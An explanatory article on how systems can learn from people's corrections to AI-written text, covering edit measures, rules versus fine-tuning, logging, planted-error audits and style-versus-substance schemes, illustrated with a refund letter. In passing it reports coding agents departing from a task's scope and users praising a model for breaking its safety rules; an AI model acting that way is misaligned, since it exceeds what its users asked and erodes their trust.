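# Learning from human corrections to AI-generated text

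## Corrections as a source of learning

People who write with a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text, seldom use all of its output unchanged. They cut a sentence, fix a date, or tell the model that the company never promises phone calls. A correction is any act of changing, rejecting or objecting to a model's output. Learning from corrections means using them so that later output needs fewer. This appeals to developers mainly because people already correct the text to get their own work done, so nobody has to pay them for it.

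A full record of a correction holds the request, the draft, the final and sometimes a reason. The request is what the person asked for, plus any other material the model had, which in a writing assistant can include the open document and the person's calendar. The draft is the text the model produced, and the final is the text the person ended up using. People who edit a letter on the screen usually give no reason, while someone who objects in conversation may leave little besides the reason. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself) to delete its temporary files before finishing, but never touch the files. When the person changes nothing, the draft and final are the same text, which *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) calls an "empty edit". This silent acceptance is the hardest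 record to interpret, because the person may have approved of the draft, been in a hurry or missed an error.

Most training on human judgement uses comparisons: a developer pays annotators to mark the better of two answers to the same request, then trains the model towards the kind of answer they chose. Unlike a comparison or a rating, a correction supplies an improved text. Misra and colleagues point out that one edited draft yields three kinds of training signal: an example to imitate (the final text), a preference (the final text over the draft) and a cost (the amount of change). They also assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result, whereas annotators' work typically needs checking. That is a fair guess about the errors users care about, but someone who needs to send a letter stops editing once it is good enough, and Misra and colleagues allow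 that the final text may still be far from the best one. A busy user can also send a draft without reading it, while annotators at least have to look at both answers.

The practice began in translation. Large institutions such as the European Commission started using machine translation in the late 1970s and had people correct the output, a job known as post-editing. *A review of the state-of-the-art in automatic post-editing* (do Carmo, Shterionov and colleagues, 2020) traces how researchers then trained machines to make the corrections, using triplets of source sentence, machine translation and human post-edit. The WMT machine translation conference first ran a competition in automatic post-editing in 2015. None of the seven systems improved on the baseline, and all of them changed text that needed no change. The organisers partly blamed inconsistent edits from crowd workers, and professional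 translators supplied the edits the next year. Human post-edits are still so scarce that *North Small Translate* (2026) used edits made by a stronger language model instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ordinary writing. It proposed learning from the changes people make to emails and summaries, and its CIPHER method had a model write down the preference behind each edit. Coding agents followed in 2026. In April, the software company Cursor announced in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* that its automatic code reviewer would draw up rules from developers' reactions. In June, *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that turns objections made in conversation into lasting rules.

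### A sample letter

Suppose an employee of a shop asks a model to tell a customer, Dana, about a refund. The draft reads:

> Your order qualifies for a refund. You may return it within 60 days. Our team will contact you shortly.

The employee edits it and sends this final:

> Hi Dana, your order qualifies for a refund. You can return it within 30 days. Please include the receipt.

The edit contains four separate corrections.

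| Correction | Draft | Final | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: greeting in place of a formal opening | We are pleased to inform you that | Hi Dana, | 7 |
| B: change of verb | may | can | 1 |
| C: change of return period | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| D: missing requirement in place of an unfounded promise | Our team will contact you shortly. | Please include the receipt. | 6 |

The last column is an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final, counted here in whole words and ignoring punctuation. For A, the shortest sequence of edits replaces "We" with "Hi" and "are" with "Dana", then deletes the remaining five words. D takes four substitutions and two deletions. The total is 15. This is the minimum because only 11 of the draft's 26 words appear in the final in the same order, so the other 15 must be deleted or replaced. To compare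 letters of different lengths, one can divide the total by the number of words in the draft, which here gives 15 / 26, or 0.58.

Translation researchers count edits differently. Their measure, HTER, counts moving a phrase as a single operation. *The use of automation in the rendition of certain articles* gives a formula for HTER that divides by the length of the final version. Dana's letter has 19 words in its final version, so the same 15 edits come to 0.79. Gao and colleagues count tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits text, and add up the raw distances without dividing. A reported edit distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit and the divisor.

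Even a well-defined distance measures only the effort of correction. Severity, the harm the uncorrected text would have done in use, needs a separate scale. Correction A accounts for nearly half of the total distance, but the stiff opening it fixed would not have harmed Dana. Correction C is only one word out of 26, but without it the shop would have promised a customer twice as long to return the goods.

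The four edits differ in what a system should learn from them. Edit A looks like a habit worth keeping, but it is unclear from one letter whether the employee greets every customer this way or only Dana, and the same greeting would be odd in a reply to a customer's lawyer. Edit B may be an accident of retyping, and there is a good case for learning nothing from it until it happens again. Edit C is the most likely to teach the wrong lesson. "Write 30 days where you would have written 60" fits the edit perfectly but is a bad rule if some goods have a longer return period. The better lesson is probably to take the period from the shop's current policy, and the real remedy may be to give the model that policy. Edit D contains two lessons. The ban on promising contact that nobody has arranged would suit nearly any letter, while the reminder about receipts suits only returns.

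None of this appears in the final text. Gao and colleagues say more generally that edits express a preference only implicitly and can be interpreted in several ways. One sentence from the employee ("sale items have 30 days") would settle C, so a reason is useful even when the draft and final text are both on file.

### Weights and rules

A system can store what it learns in the model's weights or in written rules. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model produces. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on a chosen set of examples. A rule is an instruction in ordinary words that software stores outside the model and adds to later requests. For correction A, the rule might be "open letters to customers with 'Hi' and the first name". A model fine-tuned on many corrected letters with that opening would tend to produce it without a written rule.

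Fine-tuning is expensive to repeat for each user, and Gao and colleagues point out two less obvious problems. Models usually go through safety tests before release, but those results can no longer be relied on once the weights have changed. Training a model on one task may also make it worse at others. Methods that train only a small add-on are cheaper but don't remove the safety concern. Training on many people's edits at once spreads the expense, but as Misra and colleagues note, this teaches general preferences, while learning one person's taste requires that person's own data. An employee who dislikes something a fine-tuned model has learned also cannot find it in the model and delete it.

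Turning feedback into training examples also takes work. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, collected 355 screen recordings from 24 people trying out 200 generated websites, and had a coding agent repair the sites. But a repaired site does not show how the model should have built it from the original request, so they wrote the repairs back into the log of the original construction and trained on the revised log. The recordings provided lessons that no user had put into words. For both models they fine-tuned, human judges gave the highest ratings to the version trained on problems that another model had identified in the recordings, ahead of the version trained on the users' written comments.

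Rules are easy to create, read and delete, but the model has to process them again with each request that includes them. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents and found that they raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average, with no general improvement in the task success rate. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though its sample could rule out only gains above roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. These results are evidence against files full of general background, but much weaker evidence against rules drawn from corrections, which usually aren't meant to make code pass more tests. Gloaguen also found that agents followed the instructions in the files well, and recommends such files for specifying non-standard practices.

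Agents may not follow rules well enough, even when the rules are written down. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes both the user's written instructions and the notes the agent makes from the user's corrections as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, because the agent adheres less closely to longer ones, and warns that the agent may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. Zhou and colleagues found that, across six models, agents with no rules satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences of one real user, while agents given that user's complete list of rules satisfied 55.0%. This seems inconsistent with Gloaguen's "well followed", most likely because of the choice of test. Zhou and colleagues used only 29 checks and picked preferences that the user had needed to repeat, so their figure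 probably overstates how often an agent ignores an ordinary instruction, though 55.0% is still poor for agents that had the complete list.

It makes sense for the shop to start with rules. A few employees will not produce enough letters to train on, and a manager can read a list of rules in a minute and cross out the bad ones. Training the model's weights on the corrections makes more sense when there are thousands that agree with one another, or when people can recognise what they want but cannot state it.

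### Simulated users

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from simulated users, which are language models that play the person making corrections in an experiment. Researchers use them because comparing methods takes hundreds of corrections from someone whose preferences they already know. Real people won't make that many corrections, and researchers don't know their preferences in advance.

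Gao and colleagues built their simulated user from GPT-4. They gave it a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for an encyclopedia article or an informal style with no closing for an email to a friend, and ran 200 rounds for each task. In every round, they first asked GPT-4 whether the draft met the preference, and had it rewrite the draft only if it did not. They added this check because GPT-4 always changed something when asked only to edit. With this simulated user, their method cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Zhou and colleagues' simulated users give corrections in words instead of editing the draft. Each has a profile of preferences with conditions and exceptions, and gives at most one additional correction for each question in the test.

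A simulated user of this sort reads every draft to the end and applies the same preferences in round 200 as in round 1. It also corrects only what its instructions cover. Given a profile about tone, it would make correction A every time and leave "60 days" unchanged, which is nearly the reverse of what the shop needs. Gao and colleagues also ran a small check in which three people edited 20 texts. They changed about twice as much in texts from the learning system as in texts from a system that was given the true preference (a total edit distance of 211 against 98). But the researchers had assigned the preferences these people applied, so the check is little guide to how anyone edits their own mail. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated feedback cannot capture how varied and unpredictable real collaboration is.

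### The steps of the process

Few corrections should end up as lasting rules, and in practice few seem to. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports that more than 110,000 code repositories had switched on learning in Cursor's reviewer and that this had produced more than 44,000 rules, or roughly two for every five repositories, although the tool reviews hundreds of thousands of code changes a day. A process that filters corrections in this way has seven steps. (If the aim is to change the weights, the corrections that survive the third step can become training examples instead of rules.)

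1. **Record** the request, the draft, the final and any reason the person gave.
2. **Classify** each correction. A and B change only the wording of Dana's letter, while C and D change what it asserts, promises or requires.
3. **Grade** the severity, so that the single word in C outranks the seven edits in A.
4. **Generalise** from the correction to a candidate rule, which is a drafted rule that does not yet influence output, and state its scope: the tasks and readers it covers, with any exceptions.
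5. **Promote** the candidate to an active rule once further cases support it. Cursor's reviewer keeps evaluating its candidates against new code changes before it lets them affect a review.
6. **Apply** the rule to the later requests that fall within its scope, and check whether the output obeys it.
7. **Revise** the rule when later corrections contradict it. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days, a stored "30 days" will start putting an error into every letter it touches.

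## Recording corrections

Someone who reads the log months later should be able to work out whether the draft was wrong, given the information the model had when it wrote it. The draft and the final version alone are not enough. A usable record of Dana's letter would look something like this.

| Field | Entry for Dana's letter | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request and context | The employee's request, Dana's order and the returns policy as it stood that day | Shows whether "60 days" was the model's mistake or came from an old policy |
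| Draft | All 26 words, plus any later versions the model wrote | The starting point for comparison |
| Final | All 19 words | The end point for comparison |
| Outcome | Sent | Separates a rejected draft from a letter nobody needed |
| Editor | The employee | A manager or another program might have made the change |
| Times | When the draft appeared, when the employee opened it, when it went out | A letter that goes out three seconds after opening has probably had no reader |
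| Reason | None | Settles what the edit alone leaves open |
| Model and active rules | The model's version and every rule in its instructions | Separates a missing rule from one the model ignored |

The record of a correction should include a copy of the context, not a link, because a linked document such as a returns policy may change. It should also include the model's version, which is easy to forget and hard to reconstruct later. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents but could not compare models, partly because the tool used in most of the sessions did not record which model was running.

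It also matters when logging starts. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had installed a tool that saves every prompt, answer, file edit and command. The tool links them to the commit, the version of the code that the programmer finally saved. If a programmer abandoned the agent's work entirely, the session never reached the dataset. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, and Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had ended in abandonment and scored zero. A writing assistant that saves a record only when someone presses "send" will lose its worst drafts in the same way, so it should open the record when the draft appears. (Such a log fills up with customers' names and the occasional password, which the SWE-chat researchers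 strip out before release.)

### What each signal can show

A direct edit is the most informative signal because it shows both what the person disliked and what they wanted instead. However, direct edits are rare where people can ask for changes. In SWE-chat, of every 100 lines that agents wrote, about 59 reached a commit. People deleted about 30 and rewrote fewer than 3 by hand, while the agents overwrote another 8, typically after the user had objected. A system that compared only the agent's last version with the commit would miss the 8 overwritten lines, and one that read only the chat would miss most of the 30 deleted lines. Because Tang and colleagues worked from chat logs, they left silent rejections and direct edits out of their study.

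Users' objections in conversation vary in how much information they contain. Baumann and colleagues sort them into corrections, in which the user supplies missing information or redirects the work; rejections, in which the user undoes or refuses it; and failure reports, in which the user reports that the result is broken. A failure report such as "the button still does nothing" is good evidence of a fault but gives little information about what the fault is. Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that they do this mainly when the agent departs from the task's intent, scope or direction, so an interruption is better evidence about the plan than about code quality.

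Deletions and reversals show that someone did not want the text, but a true sentence that the reader didn't need disappears in the same way as a false one. Reviewers' comments usually come with a reason and a location. They also come from someone other than the person who accepted the text, which makes them useful evidence of what that person missed, though the reviewer may merely have different taste. (Cursor's automatic reviewer learns from human reviewers' comments as well as from downvotes and replies.)

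A downvote takes a second to record but gives very little information about what was wrong with the text. Downvotes also may not reflect how often people use the text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which developers rewrote the instructions for a tool that drafts doctors' replies to patients. Downvotes fell, but the doctors did not use a larger share of the drafts.

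Drafts often go unused for reasons other than rejection. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Without the outcome field, each draft written for an unanswered message would count against the model.

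The slowest signal is whether text survives after people have accepted it. Some developers reward a model for edits that persist in a codebase. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that agents' lines did not change sooner than human ones. With each batch of changes weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given age an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change than a human's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that this result depends heavily on how survival is defined and how lines are counted. Under a syntactic definition of survival, with each line counted once, the advantage of code that agents wrote under human supervision was no longer statistically significant. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the study could have detected only hazard ratios below 0.32 or above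 3.13. Since the question remains this uncertain even with hundreds of thousands of lines, the survival of a single sentence in a letter is very weak evidence that the sentence was good.

### From a diff to separate corrections

A diff is a list of the differences between two texts, which a program makes by lining up the words or lines that match. Each run of changed words between two matching stretches may be a separate correction. In Dana's letter, seven unchanged words separate the greeting (A) from "can" (B), and three separate "can" from "30" (C), but only the word "days" separates C from the new last sentence (D). Programs often join changes that lie close together, to avoid splitting a rewritten phrase into fragments. A program that joined changes one word apart would merge the return period with the reminder about the receipt. Breaking the text at the ends of sentences before joining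 any changes prevents this.

Correction D has the opposite problem, because a single replacement both removes a promise and adds a requirement. Aligning the words can't reveal that, so a person or a model has to read the change and decide whether the employee could sensibly have made one part without the other. The same test can show that several replacements belong to one correction. Someone who changes "the customer" to "you" in five places has made one decision, and a log that counts five corrections will make a choice in a single letter look like a habit.

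Recording corrections to code takes more bookkeeping because an agent may edit a file many times before anyone looks at it. Baumann and colleagues replay every edit in order, compare the file before and after each one, and tag each line as the agent's or as older text. They then check which of the agent's lines remain in the commit. This method handles moved or rephrased text poorly, because a line-by-line comparison treats it as a deletion plus an addition. The effect was small in this study. Of 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand, 92 were permanent, 4 had come back with few changes, and 4 resembled something in the commit. The method would probably make more errors on prose, because people often move and rephrase sentences.

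### Repairs and changes of mind

Some corrections add a new requirement to a draft that was fine when the model wrote it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They had a model classify whether each objection in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% that way, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications.

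A reader of the log can sort such cases by checking whether a careful writer could have got the text right from the request and context the model had when it wrote.

- If the correction repeats something already in the request or context, it is a repair. The policy in the record says 30 days and the draft said 60.
- If it contradicts what the user asked for earlier, the user has changed their mind. In one SWE-chat session a programmer first wanted to hide a command and later wanted to remove it.
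- If it contains a fact that appears nowhere in the record, it is probably new information. The receipt in Dana's letter belongs here if the shop introduced the requirement that morning.
- If the request allowed several readings and the model picked the wrong one, both sides contributed. Tang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in 44.1% of the episodes in which an agent misread what the developer wanted, such as a request for pagination that the agent took to mean endless scrolling.

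The last case is common and hard to identify. When two of the researchers independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes, their labels matched in only 65%. A log should therefore allow "unclear" as an answer. It may even be the useful answer, since the right lesson from an ambiguous request is often to ask a question next time. Claude Code asked questions in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat. Changes of mind seem to be much rarer. According to Baumann and colleagues' labels, users redirected their goals midway in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

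### Text that nobody changed

For Misra and colleagues, an unedited draft has a cost of zero, the best possible score. This is only safe if people notice errors roughly in proportion to how much they matter. The average cost that a log records for a type of draft is closer to

recorded cost = Σ (p × d),

where the sum runs over the faults in the draft, d is the number of word edits that repair a fault, and p is the chance that the person notices the fault and bothers to fix it. Suppose the employee changes a stiff greeting nine times out of ten but notices a wrong return period only half the time. The greeting adds 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 to the average cost, and the return period adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A system that tries to lower the cost will work on greetings. And whenever the employee misses the period, a letter that promises 60 days enters the log as a final, ready for a model to imitate.

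*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user neither catches nor reacts to, and has a "mixed" category for conversations in which the user catches one problem and misses another. An edit to a letter therefore doesn't show that the employee checked all of it. They may rewrite the greeting and overlook an error in the return period.

SWE-chat allows a rough test of whether people keep more of an agent's code when it is better, and the results are a strong reason not to assume that kept code is correct. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. People kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when person and agent wrote the code together. Yet an automatic scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 added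 lines, about three times the rate for joint work (0.15). Vibe coders pushed back about as often as other users, but they were presumably reacting to what the program did on the screen, where security holes don't show. The comparison can't prove that less scrutiny caused the difference, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project and the scanner makes mistakes.

Hu and colleagues report a study in which six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, describes these drafts as unsafe if left unedited. How many dangerous drafts are sent unchanged depends on the doctors. At a 7% rate, 70 of 1,000 drafts would be dangerous. If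 doctors sent 200 of the 1,000 unchanged, including a tenth of the dangerous ones, 7 of the 200 "approved" texts, or 3.5%, would be dangerous examples in the training data.

Doctors in real clinics have rarely accepted drafts without editing them. In one pilot covered by Hu and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with no or minimal edits, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a near-universal need for edits before sending. But these were mostly pilots with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better drafts will need fewer edits, and people may naturally read them less closely, so the share of text left unedited could rise while becoming less informative.

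### The pull of the draft

Even when someone edits an AI draft carefully, the final text can be quite different from what they would have written from scratch. One study in Hu and colleagues' review compared 10,679 replies from doctors with and without access to AI drafts. Access was associated with significantly longer replies and more reading time, but no change in the time spent replying. AI drafts tend to be longer than what clinicians write, so the final replies had moved towards the drafts. In the oncology study, doctors' replies were also longer and more consistent with a draft than without one.

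A draft influences some parts of a letter more than others. Doctors in the larger study kept the drafts' pleasantries and made substantive changes elsewhere. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints some of the replies. In one, the doctor left the first paragraph of the draft alone and added details about the patient to the second. In another, the doctor cut the draft from 103 words to 59, so some editors clearly do resist its influence. People seem to fix what would be wrong to send but leave wording that just isn't their style. If so, a log of edits is least reliable on matters of taste, which a personal writing assistant is supposed to learn. A doctor who never opens with a pleasantry, but doesn't bother to delete one from a draft, will appear to like them.

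People may also keep a draft's wording because they like it. Some doctors found the drafts helpful for adding empathy, and someone who is glad of a kind sentence they had no time to write has not been misled by it. A log doesn't record whether a person kept a sentence out of gratitude or indifference. It can help to withhold the draft for a small random share of requests and compare what people write from scratch with the final versions they usually produce from drafts. This takes them extra time, so it makes sense for only a few letters a month.

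### How common and how noisy objections are

People object to chat models' responses often enough for a system to learn from it. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found feedback in 77 of 223 conversations with chat models. Of the 101 instances, only 9 were praise, and only 18 both pointed out an error and explained how to fix it. In 37, the largest group, users repeated or rephrased their request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of the later user messages in 109 conversations. About two thirds of those conversations came from the set in which the earlier study had already found feedback, so the rate for ordinary chat is probably lower. Programmers in SWE-chat objected more, pushing back in 45.7% of turns and interrupting the agent in another 4.5%.

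These objections are hard to find automatically. The 2024 study's program flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (a precision of 43%), and it found 58% of the true cases. Liu and colleagues used a better prompt but had whole conversations to label. They reached a precision of 61% but found only 36% of the true cases. Tang and colleagues used a newer model and then had it check its own work, which removed almost half of the 29,896 episodes it had extracted. In some of the discarded episodes, the agent had departed from the model's own standard of good behaviour, but the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. After the check, human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Anyone who builds such a log should plan for a similar check.

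Training on users' objections has given mixed results. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained, had a stronger model rewrite the answers using the complaints, and fine-tuned two small models on the rewrites. They compared the results with fine-tuning on rewrites that the same stronger model made without using the complaints. Using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but lowered them in all four on a test of longer, more complex requests, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suspect that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. They also found that users sometimes praise a model for breaking its safety rules, which is a reason to be careful with positive feedback too.

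In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the problem lies in the grading rather than the feedback. They planted errors in 500 sound answers, in four ways, and asked models to improve the flawed answers with and without a simulated user's feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without. In real conversations, it resolved the user's complaint in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without, while a larger model did so in 89% and 70%. A language-model judge then compared the larger model's two versions from the real conversations. When only the version made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time.

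The planted errors are convincing evidence that feedback contains information the models lack. The real conversations are weaker evidence, because the automatic check for whether a complaint had been resolved agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.81 for the planted errors). But one of Liu and colleagues' own results also supports this claim. When an automatic scorer was given only the original request, it preferred the answers that used feedback in 19% of comparisons. When it was also given the feedback, it preferred them in 48%. Some of the "noise" therefore comes from the measurement, and a judge that decides whether a correction helped should at least be given the correction.

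### Finding what people missed

The easiest way to record why someone made a correction is to let them choose a reason with one click. When someone changes a number, a name or a promise, the assistant can offer "wrong fact", "something missing", "new information", "changed my mind" and "just my style". In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft recommends using corrections as feedback and making sure users know this, but warns that repeated correction can take more effort than doing the task themselves. The question should therefore be optional and should not appear for minor edits such as a changed comma. The assistant should also let people edit all of its output as if it were their own text, as Microsoft's *Pattern 9B* advises, because no corrections can be recorded in text that people can't edit.

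Random audits can find errors that no one corrected. A second person checks a random sample of unedited letters against the request and the policy, without knowing who sent them. The sample can be small if serious errors are common. At a rate of 7%, 42 letters give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Showing that errors are rare takes a larger sample. If an audit of n letters finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 100 letters without errors rule out rates above roughly 3%. The audit should also include the unedited sentences of edited letters.

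To measure how well employees check drafts, the software puts a known error into a few of them and records whether the employee catches it. If the employee misses it, the software restores the right wording before the letter goes out. It also keeps these letters out of the training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' four types of planted error would work well here: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing one name or number with a related one, and reversing a condition. A person should check each planted error first, because the change may not make the text wrong. When the researchers inspected their corrupted answers, 92.2% of those to technical and other hard questions were actually wrong, but only 59.4% of those to creative writing requests were.

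The share of planted errors that people catch can be used to estimate how many real errors they miss. Suppose employees catch 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, and in the same period correct 30 real errors of similar kinds. The drafts then contained about 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, and about 10 went out uncorrected. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate of missed errors is too low. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, so the number of missed errors could be between about 4 and 27. A small shop would have to pool several months of letters to get an estimate precise enough to be useful.

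## Separating matters of style from errors of substance

Once a log contains separate corrections, the next step is to decide which of them fix errors and which only reflect taste. Most cases can be settled by asking whether the change alters what the text asserts, promises, omits or does for its reader. It does if Dana would believe, expect or do anything different after receiving the final version instead of the draft. What a text does includes acts such as giving permission, refusing a claim or accepting blame, even when it states no fact.

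Dana learns in either version that her order qualifies for a refund, so the new greeting (A) is stylistic, though it sounds warmer. The change from "may" to "can" (B) is also stylistic because she has permission to return the goods in either version. The new return period (C) is substantive because it changes the date by which she has to post the parcel. The new last sentence (D) is also substantive because it stops her waiting for a call and tells her to include the receipt.

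It also helps to ask whether the draft was acceptable without the change. If it was, the change is preferential. Most preferential changes are stylistic, so people tend to confuse the two, but a change can be one without being the other. "Your order qualify for a refund" needs fixing even though no customer would misunderstand it. An employee who adds that the shop also opens on Sundays has changed what the letter asserts, even though the letter was acceptable before. Correction A is necessary if the shop's style guide requires first names, and otherwise a matter of the employee's taste.

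### How researchers classify edits

In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed the classic division between surface changes, such as new punctuation, which keep a text's meaning, and text-base changes, which alter it. Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2025) explain in *UNIT* that Faigley and Witte then split text-base changes into macrostructure changes, which would also change a summary of the text, and microstructure changes, which would not. In Dana's letter, C would be a macrostructure change if the summary mentioned the deadline, and a microstructure change if the summary said only that she could have her money back.

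Later researchers mostly kept the division by meaning and rewrote the categories below it. Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut found 24 such schemes with a total of 232 categories. Only 58.6% of the categories had both a definition and an example. "Copy-editing" in one scheme overlaps with rephrasing, spelling, punctuation and changes of viewpoint in four others. The three researchers merged the schemes into one, and report that annotators agreed with each other more when using it than when using existing schemes.

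The line between style and substance also differs between schemes. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a common scheme that counts removing redundant text as a change of meaning. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) treats making a text more concise as a matter of clarity, which leaves meaning unchanged. When an employee cuts a repetitive sentence, the correction is therefore substantive under the first scheme and stylistic under the second. The example of the two Danas is a better guide here, because a sentence that only repeats its neighbour would make no difference to them.

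Du and colleagues built IteraTeR, a widely used dataset of revisions to Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. Their annotators gave each of 4,018 edits one label for the writer's purpose.

| Label | Purpose of the edit | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | More formal, concise, readable or understandable | 1,601 | 39.9% |
| Fluency | Correct grammar | 942 | 23.4% |
| Meaning-changed | New or updated information | 896 | 22.3% |
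| Coherence | Better links between ideas | 393 | 9.8% |
| Style | The writer's preferences, including tone, emotion and voice | 128 | 3.2% |
| Other | None of these, or unrecognisable | 58 | 1.4% |

Three crowd workers labelled each edit and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.36). Agreement rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits on which the workers had reached no majority. Much of the disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to separate style from substance. Annotators disagreed about 312 of the 393 coherence edits, but about 81% of the dissenting labels were clarity or fluency, which also preserve meaning. The disagreement about 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits is more worrying, because only about 61% of the dissenting labels were coherence or style. Some of the remaining dissenters presumably thought that the meaning had changed. A follow-up, *Improving Iterative Text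 Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), reports that many edits in the original data did change the meaning. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) nevertheless still uses the original categories.

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, studied revisions to schoolchildren's essays. They separated surface changes from content changes, then sorted the content changes by their effect on the argument, such as whether new evidence was relevant. Pairs of trained annotators had reached kappas of 0.80 to 0.89 with these finer labels on a batch of 117 essays. The annotators had only two essay topics to learn, which surely helped. A shop that writes categories for its own refund letters also works with a narrow range of material, so it can reasonably hope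 for better agreement than it would get from a general scheme.

Schemes for labelling revisions to scientific papers try to separate different kinds of substantive edits. *Re3* (2024) introduced a dataset of revised papers, with labels for grammar, clarity, facts or evidence, claims and everything else. Whether an edit adds information can depend on the reader, however. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reproduces an example from this dataset in which an author added the word "camera" after "Canon EOS Rebel XS". The official label is clarity, which is right for photographers, who already know what a Rebel XS is, but other readers learn something from the added word.

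People who correct translations distinguish necessary changes from preferential ones. A necessary change fixes an error or meets a requirement, while a preferential change replaces one acceptable translation with another. Smartling, a translation software company, explains in *What is MQM* that reviewers can log "preferential suggestions" as neutral, with a default weight of zero, so that they stay on file without lowering the translator's score. Grammatical text that departs from the organisation's style guide does count as an error, so a style guide turns some preferences into requirements. If the person who made a change can't name the fact, instruction or reader's need that required it, the change was probably preferential.

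Prieto Ramos's (2023) framework for legal translation, described in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, is stricter. It groups 14 types of error under accuracy, language, and fitness for purpose, and treats no error as neutral. In Dana's letter, C would be incorrect data and the missing receipt in D would be an omission, both errors of accuracy. Neither Smartling nor Prieto Ramos reports how often reviewers agree that a change was necessary. The best evidence on that comes from writers who edited the same AI-generated text.

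### What professional writers change in AI prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits. To categorize the problems, they first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. This produced about 1,600 edits and 50 descriptions, and the researchers condensed the descriptions into seven categories.

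| Category | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense | about 17% together |

Writers could also choose "other", but did so only 10 times. Of their edits, 74% replaced text, 18% deleted it and 8% inserted it. They made similar kinds of edits, in similar proportions, to text from all three models. Nothing in the list resembles correction C, because most of the paragraphs were fiction, where there is no returns policy to contradict. The corpus is therefore good evidence about style, but it doesn't show how often business letters contain errors of fact.

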